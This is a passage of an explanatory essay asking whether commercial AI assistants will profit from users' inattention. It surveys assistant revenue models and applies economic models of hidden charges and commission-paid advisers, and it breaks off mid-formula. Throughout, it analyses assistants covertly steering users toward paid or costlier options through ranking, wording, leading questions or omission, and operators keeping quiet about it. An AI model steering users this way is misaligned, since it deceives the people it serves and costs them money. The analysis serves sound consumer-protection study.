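# Will commercial AI assistants profit from their users' inattention?

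## How AI assistants earn money and what users can fail to notice

An AI assistant is an AI system that advises a user in conversation or carries out tasks for them. An advisory assistant recommends and reminds, while an executing assistant can also buy products or cancel services. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is one of the largest, with more than 1.2 billion weekly users by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

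AI assistants are expensive to run, and the companies that run them (operators) can get the money from users, from advertisers, or from sellers whose goods the assistant recommends. Payments to the operator from anyone other than the user are third-party payments. People use an assistant partly to avoid checking things themselves, so an operator might earn more from users who overlook prices, sponsorship or renewal dates than from users who watch them. The size of the difference depends on who pays the operator and what they pay for.

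### Where the money comes from

The simplest source of income is the subscription, which is widely used in late 2026. OpenAI sells several consumer plans, alongside services for businesses and developers. User fees may not support the whole industry, though. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey of how AI agents may change markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that human agents often charge a percentage of the transaction, and that these fees can be high because the best agents are scarce and strong incentives make them work harder. They expect AI agents to charge less, because software can be copied at almost no cost and isn't motivated by money. They think the market could come to resemble web search, with assistants funded entirely by advertising, if extra quality soon stops mattering to users. But they also think assistants for high-stakes purchases could stay expensive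 if results improve with the computing power spent on a task.

Some AI assistants also show labelled ads beside their answers. OpenAI began testing these in the United States on February 9, 2026, for users of its free plan and a cheaper paid plan called Go, and promises in *Ads in ChatGPT* that they do not influence answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026), which surveys company documents, reports that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews also carry ads, while Anthropic has said its assistant Claude will stay ad-free. ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Spread over more than a billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar a year each. Many users see no ads, so this average understates what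 OpenAI earns from those who do, but it suggests that an operator has considerable room to earn more per person.

Commissions on purchases have developed less steadily. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes Instant Checkout, which let users buy inside the chat and charged the merchant a fee on each completed sale. Lagonsin's *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (2026) reported that merchants on the shop platform Shopify paid 4%. That is $16 on a $400 purchase, many times what advertising brings in from an average user in a year. When the market research firm EMARKETER compared the companies, Google and Microsoft were charging Shopify merchants nothing extra for chatbot purchases. OpenAI then scaled back, announcing in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that merchants could use their own checkouts, although TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation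 still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners.

Commissions are better established where a marketplace runs the assistant. Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* estimates that a typical outside seller on Amazon with $1 million in annual sales pays roughly $150,000 in referral fees and another $100,000 to $150,000 for advertising. Amazon's shopping assistant now carries sponsored prompts. Amazon Ads has also introduced a format for the Alexa+ assistant that lets a customer go from an ad to a completed purchase in one conversation, so a single company can collect money for the ad, the advice and the sale.

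The remaining channel is payment for favourable treatment inside the answer, where a label makes a large difference. Labelled placement is already being tested. *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes a format that adds a paid entry, marked "Sponsored", to a list of recommendations in AI Mode, Google's conversational search service. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, describes screenshots from August 31 that show a row of sponsored bed sheets between an explanation of fabric weaves and the assistant's follow-up questions. A year earlier, Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from the chatbot Grok, to help "pay for those expensive GPUs" (Fortune, 2025).

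Unlabelled payment, where a seller buys more favourable wording or a higher rank without the user knowing, is so far only a fear. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system that disclosed an open auction for inserting sponsored content into an answer's text. Researchers have designed such auctions, including some that run for each word fragment as the model writes. The lack of documentation offers limited reassurance, because a private deal between a seller and an operator would not show up in a survey of public documents.

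### Following a request for a flight

Suppose a user types "find me a flight to New York for the last weekend in November". A payment could alter each of several steps before the user sees any fare.

The assistant first needs a place to search. A ChatGPT user can name a travel company's app, such as Expedia's, and the search runs there. ChatGPT can also suggest an app unprompted, and EMARKETER found it unclear how that would work when several companies offer similar services. An operator that took money at this stage could shape the outcome without changing any fares, because airlines and agencies outside the chosen app would be missing from the results. The risk is greater when the seller's own platform supplies the assistant. Shahidi and colleagues call this a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers, and contrast it with an agent the user brings from site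 to site. A platform's agent is convenient and well connected to the platform's data, but the platform could bias it.

Next the assistant narrows the options by asking, for example, whether the user minds a stopover or would find a flexible ticket worthwhile. These questions are sensible, but they can also lead the user toward a more expensive fare.

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, describe how advertising could enter an assistant's answers. A model produces its output from the user's query and other information, including what it learned in training, documents it retrieves, and results from tools. An ordinary advertisement is separate from this process and doesn't change the output. A "generative advertisement" is added to the information the model uses, so the model writes its answer from sponsored and unsponsored material together. If a user asked about flights, for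 example, the model might receive an airline's paid text about legroom alongside the timetable. Its answer might then describe a middling fare as good value for a tall passenger without saying anything false.

Qiu and Mei offer a way to measure such an effect. They define commercial influence as

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

where *x* is a product (here, a particular fare), *u* the user's preferences, *c* the conversation and situation, and *π* the commercial intervention, such as a payment from the airline. The second term is the chance that the assistant recommends the same fare with no intervention. If it would recommend the fare to 30 in every 100 such travellers with the payment and to 18 without it, the influence is 12 percentage points. A traveller sees one answer and has no way to see the other, so even a careful reader can't work out the difference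 from a single conversation.

Their definition is broader than the one needed here, because it also covers a seller who rewrites its product page to sway the model and pays the operator nothing. That seller creates a security problem, which the operator has good reason to fix. Here, steering means moving a user toward an option because it earns the operator money, whether by ranking, wording, questions or omission. This includes an operator favouring its own products, even though no outsider has paid.

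Advertising may also appear around the answer. Google said in May 2026 that Booking and Expedia would soon be able to place special offers within a person's AI-assisted trip planning. Payment comes last. With the travel apps in ChatGPT, users search in the chat and pay on the travel agency's own site, as Ionescu reported in *The Paypers*. A bag fee, a seat fee or a trial membership may appear there, after the user has compared the options and more or less decided.

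### What users fail to notice

An inattentive user is one who does not notice, remember or act on a cost or conflict of interest that affects them. Nearly everyone is inattentive some of the time. But inattention covers different failures, and with an AI assistant they concern different things and make money for different parties.

One thing users can fail to notice is that they are still paying for the assistant itself. Plans that renew until the customer cancels use a negative option, a sales term that treats a customer's silence or failure to cancel as consent to be charged. The same kind of term was at issue in the US Federal Trade Commission's case over Amazon Prime. Shahidi and colleagues observe that the costs of operating an agent, unlike those of training its underlying model, mostly vary with use. A subscriber who has forgotten the subscription therefore pays the full fee and costs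 almost nothing to serve. This gives operators an incentive to profit from inattention even if all their revenue comes from subscriptions and no advertisers or sellers are involved.

Users can also fail to notice that advice is sponsored, sometimes because they pass over a label. One of the screenshots PPC Land described shows a sponsored listing for headphones at $134.63, with four bullet points of model-written description in the same style as the answer around it. A block at the foot of the page offered what looked like a single model of headphones from four shops, at prices from $198.99 to $348.72. Somebody who took the whole page for disinterested advice could overpay by a wide margin. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which users often failed to detect advertisements woven into a chatbot's replies. In other cases the influence lies in which options the assistant left out, so closer reading,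 which might help with a faint label, would do little.

Users can also fail to notice charges by the sellers an assistant deals with. A shrouded attribute is a price or feature that a seller could reveal before purchase but keeps out of view, such as a bag fee that appears after the traveller has picked a flight. The assistant's operator can gain from such a fee without hiding anything itself. If the assistant ranks flights by base fare, it favours airlines that have moved more of their price into extras, and an operator on commission takes a share of the resulting sale.

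An assistant could equally well protect inattentive users, since software can read every fee schedule in full. Shahidi and colleagues think the case for AI agents cutting sellers' excess earnings is strongest in markets where firms exploit customers' biases and limited reasoning. Their example is mobile phone contracts, where many people choose a plan that does not fit their expected use. Whether an assistant reveals a hidden charge or passes it on to the user depends partly on its abilities and partly on what its operator earns from the sale.

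Naive users do not foresee a hidden cost, while sophisticated users do and can avoid it, for example by packing a bag small enough to go under the seat or setting a reminder to cancel a trial before it runs out. A forgetful person can still be sophisticated if she knows she forgets renewals and therefore refuses free trials, though she may be naive about sponsored advice. The distinction will matter for competition because naive users do not count the hidden cost when they choose between rival offers.

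### Gain, conduct and competition

"Will AI assistants profit from their users' inattention?" runs together several questions that need different evidence.

- **Can an operator gain from inattention?** Economic theory bears on this, as do records of what sellers in older markets have earned from forgotten subscriptions and overlooked fees.
- **Do operators do so now?** This concerns conduct, and the evidence lies in billing terms and in tests of how deployed assistants behave.
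- **Would rivalry stop them?** The answer turns on whether a more honest competitor could win customers away.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. An operator may have the ability and the motive to steer its users but hold back for fear of losing them. Shahidi and colleagues note that doubts about whose interests a platform's agent serves could reduce demand for it. This fear restrains the operator only to the extent that users suspect they are being steered.

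Competition can remove an operator's profit from inattention without removing the harm to users. Suppose an assistant costs its operator $10 for each month a subscriber uses it, and nothing for a month they don't. Ten people sign up for a project lasting one month. Five cancel on time, and the other five forget and pay for two more months without using the assistant. At a fee of $10 a month, the operator collects $200 and spends $100, and all of its $100 profit comes from the months people forgot to cancel.

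If rivals enter the market, they can undercut the $10 fee and still cover their costs, until the price falls to $5. At that price, the ten months of real use bring in $50 and the ten forgotten months bring in another $50, which leaves no profit. The forgetful subscribers still pay $15 each for a service that costs $10 to provide, while the punctual ones pay $5. This is a cross-subsidy, in which customers who pay a charge fund a lower price for those who avoid it. The low price also causes some waste, because a person who values the month at only $6 will now sign up for a service that costs $10 to provide.

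Competition does not always eliminate the profit. If something kept the fee in this example from dropping below $8, the operator would collect $160 and keep $60, however many rivals it had. A free assistant plausibly has such a price floor at zero, because an operator that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and never came back.

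## Economic models of hidden charges: when competition fails to remove them

In the subscription example, five people kept paying for a service they no longer used, and no rival told them. A rival might have expected to win them over by exposing the problem and offering a fairer plan. The economist Shapiro made this argument about hidden charges in 1995, writing that manufacturers in a competitive market have a direct incentive to tell buyers the total cost of a product and to offer a lower one. Gabaix and Laibson quote him in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) and then show when the argument fails.

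### Why an honest rival may win no customers

Gabaix and Laibson describe sellers of a base good, such as a flight, who also sell an add-on, such as a checked bag. Events run in this order:

1. Each seller sets a headline price and an add-on price, and decides whether to reveal the add-on price or hide it. Revealing it costs nothing.
2. Buyers choose a seller. Naive buyers, a share *α* of the total, compare headline prices and don't think about the add-on. If any seller reveals its add-on price, some of them take notice and from then on behave like sophisticated buyers toward every seller. Sophisticated buyers assume that a hidden price is high, and can go to some trouble in advance, worth *e* to them, to do without the add-on.
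3. Buyers who took no precautions see the add-on price and pay it.

The add-on price has a ceiling, *p̄*, because a higher charge would drive customers away, prompt complaints or break a rule. Avoiding the add-on costs less than this ceiling, so anyone who expects the full charge prefers to avoid it.

If every buyer were sophisticated, hiding would achieve nothing. They would assume the worst about any price they couldn't see, and a seller with a lower one would reveal it. Naive buyers change this. A seller that hides its add-on price has no reason to set it below the ceiling, since naive buyers aren't looking and sophisticated buyers expect the maximum anyway. It earns *p̄* from each naive buyer and nothing extra from the rest, which averages *αp̄* per customer. Rivals compete for these profitable customers by cutting the headline price, the only price naive buyers compare. Let *C* be the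 cost of serving a customer plus a normal markup, and suppose the add-on costs nothing to supply. The headline price *p* then falls to

$$p = C - \alpha\bar p$$

A sophisticated buyer at such a seller bears this price plus the trouble *e*. A rival with no hidden charge has to ask for *C*. The sophisticated buyer prefers the seller with the hidden charge if

$$C - \alpha\bar p + e < C, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \alpha > \frac{e}{\bar p}$$

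Gabaix and Laibson derive the same condition for a shrouding equilibrium, in which every seller hides the charge and none gains by revealing it. They set costs to zero in their main text and restore them in a footnote, where they get the same headline price. Sarver (2024) shows in the lecture slides *Shrouded Attributes* that if the add-on costs *ĉ* to supply, the threshold becomes (*e* − *ĉ*)/(*p̄* − *ĉ*).

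Suppose it costs an airline $70 to carry a passenger, including a normal markup. Bag fees can go up to $20, packing light to avoid them is a nuisance worth $8, and 60% of travellers are naive. That share is above the threshold of 8/20, or 40%, so the airlines hide the fee. The fee brings in an average of $12 per passenger, so the headline fare drops to $58. Naive travellers pay $78 in total. Sophisticated travellers pay $58 and bear $8 of nuisance, which is equivalent to paying $66.

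Now a rival exposes the bag fee and offers a $70 fare with the bag included. A naive traveller who hears about it could switch and pay $70, but she stays because she can now pack light and bear only $66. The rival could match $66 only by giving up $4 a passenger, and Gabaix and Laibson prove that no such price cut is profitable. Her current airline loses money because she no longer pays for the bag. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Teaching a customer about a hidden charge helps the customer but neither seller, so neither has a reason to do it.

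The result depends on how many travellers are naive:

| Share of naive travellers | Headline fare if airlines hide the fee | Naive traveller pays | Sophisticated traveller bears | Rival's all-in fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $58 | $78 | $66 | $70 |
| 50% | $60 | $80 | $68 | $70 |
| 30% | $64 | $84 | $72 | $70 |

At 30%, hiding the fee brings in only $6 per passenger, and an informed traveller does better with the rival. The rival could profit from the change by advertising a $63 fare and an open bag fee of $7.50, for a total of $70.50. Informed travellers prefer that to $72, and travellers who missed the news see $63 instead of $64, so they choose the rival too. Airlines then stop hiding the fee, and the market settles at a $62 fare with an open $8 bag fee. Everyone pays $70, and nobody packs light to avoid the fee.

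Hidden fees are easier to sustain in this model when avoiding them costs less. If packing light cost travellers only $2, the threshold would fall from 40% to 10%, because informed travellers would have even less reason to leave an airline with a hidden fee. A tool that helps careful buyers avoid hidden charges could therefore save them money but make the honest rival less appealing.

The naive share in real markets is harder to estimate. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the printer, and a British survey in which half the respondents said they had no idea what their bank charged for common services. These figures probably overstate naivety in the model's sense, because someone who has never looked up the price of ink may still expect it to be high.

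### Who pays for the low headline price

The low fare in the example is a cross-subsidy. Naive travellers pay $8 more than their trip costs, while sophisticated travellers bear $4 less, counting their nuisance. Even after allowing for the size of each group, the naive travellers lose more than the sophisticated travellers gain, because the nuisance benefits no one. This waste averages $3.20 per passenger.

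If teaching naive travellers about the fee cuts their share from 60% to 50%, those who learn save $10 each. But the headline fare rises by $2 for everyone else, including the travellers who still pay the bag fee, and more people waste effort on packing light. Airlines stop hiding the fee only when the share falls below 40%. Sarver passes on a point from the economist Kőszegi: nobody believes that they are naive, so everyone believes that they gain from the cross-subsidy. That would make it hard to build public support for ending it.

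Armstrong and Vickers (2012), in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges*, study charges such as fees for unauthorised overdrafts. In some markets, they explain, naive customers benefit from the presence of sophisticated ones, while in others competition makes the naive subsidise the sophisticated, "arguably unfairly". They conclude that the case for regulation depends largely on how much one cares about who pays. The same concern arises if only some people have an AI assistant that avoids fees for them, because sellers might then raise headline prices for everyone. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated car-rental market.

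### When the headline price cannot fall

Sellers in the Gabaix-Laibson model earn only their normal markup because competition makes them pass the hidden revenue on to buyers through lower headline prices. In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) study a market where a price floor stops this. Buyers in this market cannot avoid the hidden charge, and in the basic version of the model they are all naive. Sellers keep whatever hidden revenue the floor stops them from passing on, as with the $8 minimum fee in the subscription example.

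A seller in this position could still try to win customers by revealing the charge and lowering it. But buyers who learn about the charge discover that every version of the product costs more than they thought, and may decide not to buy at all. Silence is the better choice for a seller if

$$s\,(f + a - c) \ge v - u - c$$

where *s* is the seller's market share, *f* the price floor, *a* the largest possible hidden charge and *c* the cost of serving a customer. The buyer values the product at *v* and the best alternative at *u*. The left side is the seller's share of the profits from hiding. The right side is the most it could earn per buyer by being open and serving the whole market.

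When a product is worth less to buyers than it costs to make, the right side is negative. No seller can profit by revealing the charge, because informed buyers would not pay enough to cover the cost. Sellers therefore keep the charge hidden, however many competitors there are. When the product is worth its cost and there are many sellers, at least one has such a small share of the hidden profits that it prefers to reveal the charge and take the market.

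The existence of a better product can help hidden charges persist. Suppose a transparent and superior alternative sells at cost. Sophisticated buyers choose it, so they put no pressure on sellers of the inferior product. If one of those sellers revealed its hidden charge, its naive customers would move to the superior product, on which no seller earns a margin. Sellers of the inferior product therefore have a strong incentive to keep the charge hidden, and they can afford advertising or commissions to advisers who recommend their product.

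Heidhues and colleagues apply this model to mutual funds. They read US law as barring funds from paying new investors to join, so the entry fee cannot go below zero. Many investors also overlook the annual management fee. Actively managed funds grew from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012, even though cheap index funds were available and, by many researchers' estimates, served investors better. The model explains this growth well, but the growth is not a clean test of the model. Some economists dispute that active funds are worse, and Heidhues and colleagues treat the lack of investor education as part of the evidence that they are.

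### A free assistant that steers its users

Neither model is about AI, so applying them to assistants is an interpretation. For a free assistant, the headline price is zero, and the shrouded attribute is steering, which costs users money by leading them to worse purchases. Checking the assistant's recommendations elsewhere is the equivalent of packing light.

In the Gabaix-Laibson model, an honest rival must offer an informed user something better than keeping the free assistant and double-checking its advice. Suppose the rival charges $10 a month, and double-checking a month's purchases takes $4 worth of the user's time. An informed user would keep the free assistant for recipes and letters and check its shopping advice elsewhere. A campaign against steering would then teach people to double-check but win the rival few subscribers. Someone who relies on the assistant to choose insurance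 or medical products might switch, because checking that advice could take more than $10 worth of effort.

As a numerical example of the price-floor model, suppose a free assistant costs its operator $4 a month per user, steering takes $10 a month from each user and passes it all to the operator, and users value the assistant at $5 a month compared with having none. Each user then loses $5 a month on balance, and the operator makes $6. If four equal operators share the market, each earns $1.50 per user in the whole market by staying silent about the steering. An operator could earn at most $1 by disclosing the steering and charging a fee instead, so all four stay silent. With ten operators, staying silent earns each only 60 cents, and at least one has a reason to disclose.

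Suppose the market also has a paid assistant with no steering, worth $9 a month to users and sold at its cost of $6. It offers users a real gain of $3, but the free one appears to offer $5, so naive users stay with the free one. A free operator that admitted to steering would lose its users to the paid assistant, so even ten free operators would now keep quiet.

These results assume that the operator gains whatever the user loses, but steering may earn the operator much less than that. At the 4% fee some merchants paid on purchases inside ChatGPT, moving a user from a $300 product to an equally good one at $400 would cost the user $100 and earn the operator an extra $4. If steering cost each user $10 a month but brought the operator only $5, the profit per user in the example would shrink from $6 to $1. Each of four operators would then earn 25 cents by staying silent and would do better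 to disclose the steering. In these models, honest rivals therefore have a better chance where steering costs users much more than it earns operators, provided users can be convinced that it is happening.

That proviso matters a lot, because both models assume that revealing a charge is free and that the people who notice it believe what they learn. An airline can print its competitor's bag fee in an advertisement, but to show that a rival's assistant steers users, an AI company would need to know what that assistant would have recommended without the payment. Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that it is extreme to assume a firm can educate every buyer for free, and they find that firms are more likely to hide charges when educating buyers costs money or reaches only some of them. Steering is also harder to notice than a fee, because a traveller eventually sees the charge for her bag, while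 someone steered to the wrong headphones may never find out.

### Paying users back with better service

Operators of free assistants have little room to cut prices, but they could compete by offering higher usage limits or more capable models until they had spent all they earned from steering users. Users would then get something for what they lost, much as travellers get a lower fare. This is a serious reply because a higher usage limit, like a price cut, costs the operator money for each user and can attract new users quickly.

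*Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) partly supports it. The paper attributes the price floor to people who would sign up only for a cash reward, and compares a seller's incentive to improve its product with its incentive to invent a new hidden charge. When a product is worth less than it costs, an improvement that rivals can't copy is very valuable to the seller because it brings in all the rivals' customers and the hidden profits they generate. When the product is worth its cost, the incentive to improve it is weaker, because rivals who lost their customers would reveal the hidden charges and the innovator would lose its own hidden profits.

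If rivals can copy an improvement, a seller has no incentive to make it, because it gains no customers and can't earn more from the ones it has. But a new hidden charge pays off even if everyone copies it. An operator with a quarter of the market that found a way to extract another $2 a month from each of its users would gain 50 cents a month per user in the whole market. It might even want to share the method, since rivals who earn more from hidden charges are less tempted to expose them. Whether operators invest in better service or better steering may therefore depend on how long rivals take to copy an improvement in an assistant.

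Extra service may also be worth less to users than it costs. If operators spend the whole $6 on additional computing that users value at $2, their profits disappear, but the user in the earlier example still loses $3 a month. Mulligan and Tsui (2016) argue more generally in *The Upside-down Economics of Regulated and Otherwise Rigid Prices* that quality need not balance a market as prices do, because higher quality can reduce how much people are willing to pay for quantity. For example, a better answer might save a user four follow-up questions, which would leave the operator with four fewer chances to show an ad.

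Finally, Bennet (2011), in *What role does economics have to play in contingent charges regulations*, notes that sellers hand back all of their hidden profits only under perfect competition for the main product, and that the customers who benefit may not be the ones who paid. If a free assistant handed back profits through higher usage limits, heavy users would benefit most, while the cost would fall on those who buy what it recommends. The reply therefore casts doubt on whether operators would keep the profits from steering, but gives less reason to think that the users who lose money would get it back.

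### Users who suspect something

Gabaix and Laibson's naive buyers never think about the hidden charge unless somebody tells them. Many users of free services are warier, and know the saying "If you're not paying for the product, you are the product". In *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers*, Antler and Spiegler (2024) model buyers who try to infer hidden charges from headline prices but overlook some of what determines them. Adding such buyers to a market of fully rational ones raises the headline price, because the most optimistic buyers are willing to pay more. The higher price draws in sellers who are less skilled at extracting hidden charges, so the average hidden charge falls. The optimists still pay more than they expected.

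This result is more encouraging than the one for complete neglect, but it requires buyers' estimates to be right on average. If most users underestimate how much an assistant steers them, it doesn't apply.

People may also become more careful when carelessness costs them more. Gabaix and Laibson suggested this as an extension of their model, and Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, develop the idea for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. In one of their examples, a naive borrower takes a loan with low minimum payments, intending to repay it early, but then pays only the minimum and runs up interest. A sophisticated borrower expects this and chooses a loan with fixed payments.

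Balzer and Young call the loss from staying naive the depth of exploitation, *x*. Each customer compares it with the personal cost of working out the trap, in time, effort or fees for advice, and becomes sophisticated if the loss is larger. If *F*(*x*) is the share who do so, the share who remain naive, 1 − *F*(*x*), is the reach of exploitation. A seller with no competitors chooses *x* to maximise

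$$[1 - F(x)]\,[x - L(x)]$$

where *L*(*x*) is the part of the customer's loss that goes to waste and never reaches the seller. Suppose half the loss is waste, and the cost of working out the trap is spread evenly between $0 and $20. At a depth of $10, half the customers stay naive and the seller gains $5 from each, or $2.50 per customer overall. At $16, it gains $8 from each naive customer but only a fifth remain naive, so the average falls to $1.60. The seller stops at $10, although it would have gone to $20 if naivety were fixed. Even customers who never work out the trap benefit from the possibility that others will.

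A single seller exploits naive customers less if customers are quick to catch on, but competition can remove this restraint. Competing sellers must make their offers look as attractive as possible to naive customers, and a seller that exploited them less would have to offer something that looked worse. Competition still transfers profits to customers, so it often leaves them better off. In some cases, though, exploitation increases so much that the effort people spend protecting themselves outweighs the gain. In those cases, the share of naive customers falls or stays the same, which an observer could mistake for a sign that the market is correcting itself.

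Education can backfire in a similar way. If a programme mainly helps people who would have caught on fairly easily, those left behind are the least likely to notice deeper exploitation, so the seller can take more from them. Programmes work better when they help the people who find it hardest to catch on. Help that arrives later has a different problem, because people who expect it make less effort themselves.

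Balzer and Young assume that customers judge correctly how much they would gain from looking into a contract, even before they know what they would find. They defend this as a simple stand-in for learning from experience or advice. The assumption seems reasonable for a fee that appears on a bank statement every month. With steering, users have little sense of how much they are losing, so deeper steering may not make them much more careful. To the extent that it does, an operator would do best to take small amounts from many people, since few would spend an evening investigating a one-dollar loss.

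### When competition does correct the problem

The models also identify circumstances in which hiding breaks down:

- Few buyers are naive, or the charge is hard to avoid compared with its size. In the flight example, fewer than 40% of travellers would have to be naive.
- Informed buyers want the same product and cannot dodge the charge. They then look for the lowest total price, which protects naive buyers too. If half the users in the four-operator example were informed, silence would earn each operator 75 cents instead of $1.50, less than the $1 available from openness. This works only if the product is worth its cost and informed users have not left for a better one.
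- An honest rival earns a good margin. Heidhues and colleagues show that a company with a cost advantage in the superior product will expose the inferior one if that advantage exceeds its share of the hidden profits. Their example is Vanguard, which has promoted cheap index funds for decades. But Vanguard's margins are thin, and in 1999 it spent only about $8 million on advertising while managing $442 billion. An operator that sells only ad-free subscriptions would have the same motive to warn people about steering, and the same limit if its margins were thin.
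- Buyers learn quickly. In an extension by Gabaix and Laibson, a buyer faces the charge repeatedly. If there are ten occasions and naive buyers catch on after six, the naive share that guarantees a shrouding equilibrium in the flight example rises from 40% to 67%. They cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account. New customers keep arriving, however, and sellers keep inventing new charges.
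- The hidden feature is good news. If buyers don't know about an extra that they would gladly pay for, telling them makes them keener to buy, so some seller will.
- Sellers already disclose. When a market is open, a seller that raises its add-on price to the maximum can collect it only from buyers who ignore the published prices. Sarver shows that openness and hiding can both be stable under the same conditions. With 60% of travellers naive, open pricing can last if disclosure costs nothing and reaches more than a third of them. A rule that made every airline reveal its bag fee at once might therefore bring the fee down from $20 to $8, even though no airline would have gone first.

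## Economic models of advisers paid by sellers

When an assistant steers its users, the hidden attribute is the advice. Economists have studied advisers paid by sellers mostly in finance and medicine, where fund companies pay brokers and drug companies give doctors gifts. An AI assistant that earns money from sellers is in a similar position, because it has information about what the user needs and sellers want to influence its recommendations.

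### How a commission changes a recommendation

*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models a customer who must choose between products A and B without knowing which would suit her better. An adviser with private information believes A is the better match with probability *q*. The sellers offer the adviser commissions *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> on a sale. The adviser also loses *w* if the customer buys the wrong product, whether through a fine, lost business or a bad conscience.

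Recommending A brings the adviser *f*<sub>A</sub> minus an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*w*, and recommending B brings *f*<sub>B</sub> minus *qw*. The adviser therefore recommends A whenever *q* is at least

$$q^* = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{f_A - f_B}{2w}$$

Suppose an adviser recommends one of two laptops, A or B, only one of which suits the customer, and a poor match costs the adviser $20. With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever laptop is more likely to suit the customer. If the commission is $12 on A and $4 on B, the adviser recommends A whenever it has more than a 30% chance of suiting the customer, so some customers are told to buy A when B is more than twice as likely to suit them. If a poor match costs the adviser only $8, the adviser recommends A to everyone.

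Only the difference between the commissions biases the advice. Two sellers with equal costs will offer equal commissions, and the cutoff stays at one half however little the adviser cares about the customer. An adviser who cares less collects more money, because sellers offer higher commissions when payment has more influence on the advice. Competition between sellers can therefore leave advice unbiased, but only if the sellers have similar margins and all take part in the bidding. A small shop that can't afford commissions would lose out, and so might any shop competing with the operator's own products. The basic model also assumes that the adviser always prefers a sale to no sale, so equal commissions wouldn't help someone who should buy nothing.

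If product A costs less to make, its seller has a larger margin and pays a higher commission. Some bias toward A is then efficient, because its lower cost can make up for suiting the customer slightly less well. Disclosure reduces commissions, since customers who see a seller raise its commission will pay less for its product when the adviser recommends it. But it reduces A's commission the most. Inderst and Ottaviani find that disclosure improves efficiency when the adviser cares little about how well the product suits the customer and reduces it when the adviser cares a lot.

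### What changes when customers are naive

These customers all understand the adviser's incentives. Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, compare such "wary" customers with naive ones, who think commissions have no effect on advice. In their model, customers choose between a premium product and either a basic product or no purchase, and the adviser must make an effort to learn what suits each customer.

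Commissions can be useful when customers are wary. Suppose the premium product suits one customer in ten. An adviser with no commission could recommend the basic product to everyone, be right 90% of the time and avoid the work of finding the exceptions. A moderate commission on the premium product gives the adviser a reason to look for them. Wary customers expect some bias and take it into account when they decide what to pay. But once the commission is as large as the adviser's loss from a poor match, the adviser stops investigating and recommends the premium product to everyone.

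Naive customers underestimate how often they will end up with the premium product. Suppose the adviser will recommend it to 60% of customers, but customers expect 30%. Raising the premium product's price by $10 then costs the average customer $6, but she expects it to cost her $3, so she accepts the increase in exchange for $3 off the advice fee. The seller and adviser together gain $3 per customer. They can repeat this until the fee reaches zero, the lowest it can go.

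If all customers are naive, the model predicts free advice, high product prices and high commissions. Free AI assistants fit this description, although a company might also charge nothing to attract users quickly.

In this model, a cap or ban on commissions makes naive customers better off but can hurt wary ones, who lose the benefit of a better-informed adviser. A general warning would be enough to protect naive customers if it made them wary, which gives sellers a reason not to issue one. But a warning might not work. Inderst and Ottaviani cite experiments as signs that many people rely too much on advice even when they know the adviser's incentives. In one, people guessed the number of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could inspect it closely. The guesses were 28% higher when the advisers earned more for high guesses than when they earned more for accurate ones.

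### When advisers compete

*Deception under Competitive Intermediation* (Murooka, 2013) studies whether advisers will compete for customers by explaining what is wrong with the product their rivals recommend. In the model, one type of seller offers a transparent product, and another offers a deceptive one with a hidden fee, defect or risk. Both pay commissions to competing advisers, who choose which product to offer and whether to tell customers about the hidden feature. Murooka finds that an equilibrium in which nobody tells customers exists if and only if customers misjudge the deceptive product badly enough.

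A simplified example, not Murooka's own, suggests why the size of the mistake matters. Suppose four intermediaries share the market equally. The transparent seller can afford a commission of $10 per customer, while the deceptive seller can pay out everything its hidden fee brings in. If the fee brings in $60 per customer, an intermediary that keeps quiet earns $60 on a quarter of the customers, or $15 averaged over the whole market. If it explained the fee and won every customer for the transparent product, it would average only $10, so it keeps quiet. If the fee brings in only $20, keeping quiet averages $5, and explaining the fee is more profitable.

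More competition between sellers may not help customers either. *Intermediation and Steering* models intermediaries that weigh both sellers' prices and their commissions. It finds that steering raises both prices and commissions, and that prices rise as more sellers compete. This is likely because sellers bidding for the same recommendation pass the cost on to customers. Customers gain from using the intermediary only if searching for themselves would be difficult enough. This could matter for AI assistants, which may recommend one or two products where a search page would list dozens.

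### Ads that inform some users and mislead others

Advertising can be useful to people who interpret it correctly. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers entertainment and can charge a subscription, show ads, or do both. Each ad gives a user some information about whether a product would suit her, but targeting also makes some unsuitable products look appealing. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it. The equivalent of a naive user would be someone who underestimates how often an AI assistant praises an unsuitable product because the seller has paid.

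Let *h* be the share of users whom the product suits, *φ*<sub>1</sub> the chance that its ad appeals to one of them, and *φ*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it appeals to someone it doesn't suit. After seeing an appealing ad, a sophisticated user believes that the product suits her with probability

$$\frac{\varphi_1 h}{\varphi_1 h + \varphi_0 (1-h)}$$

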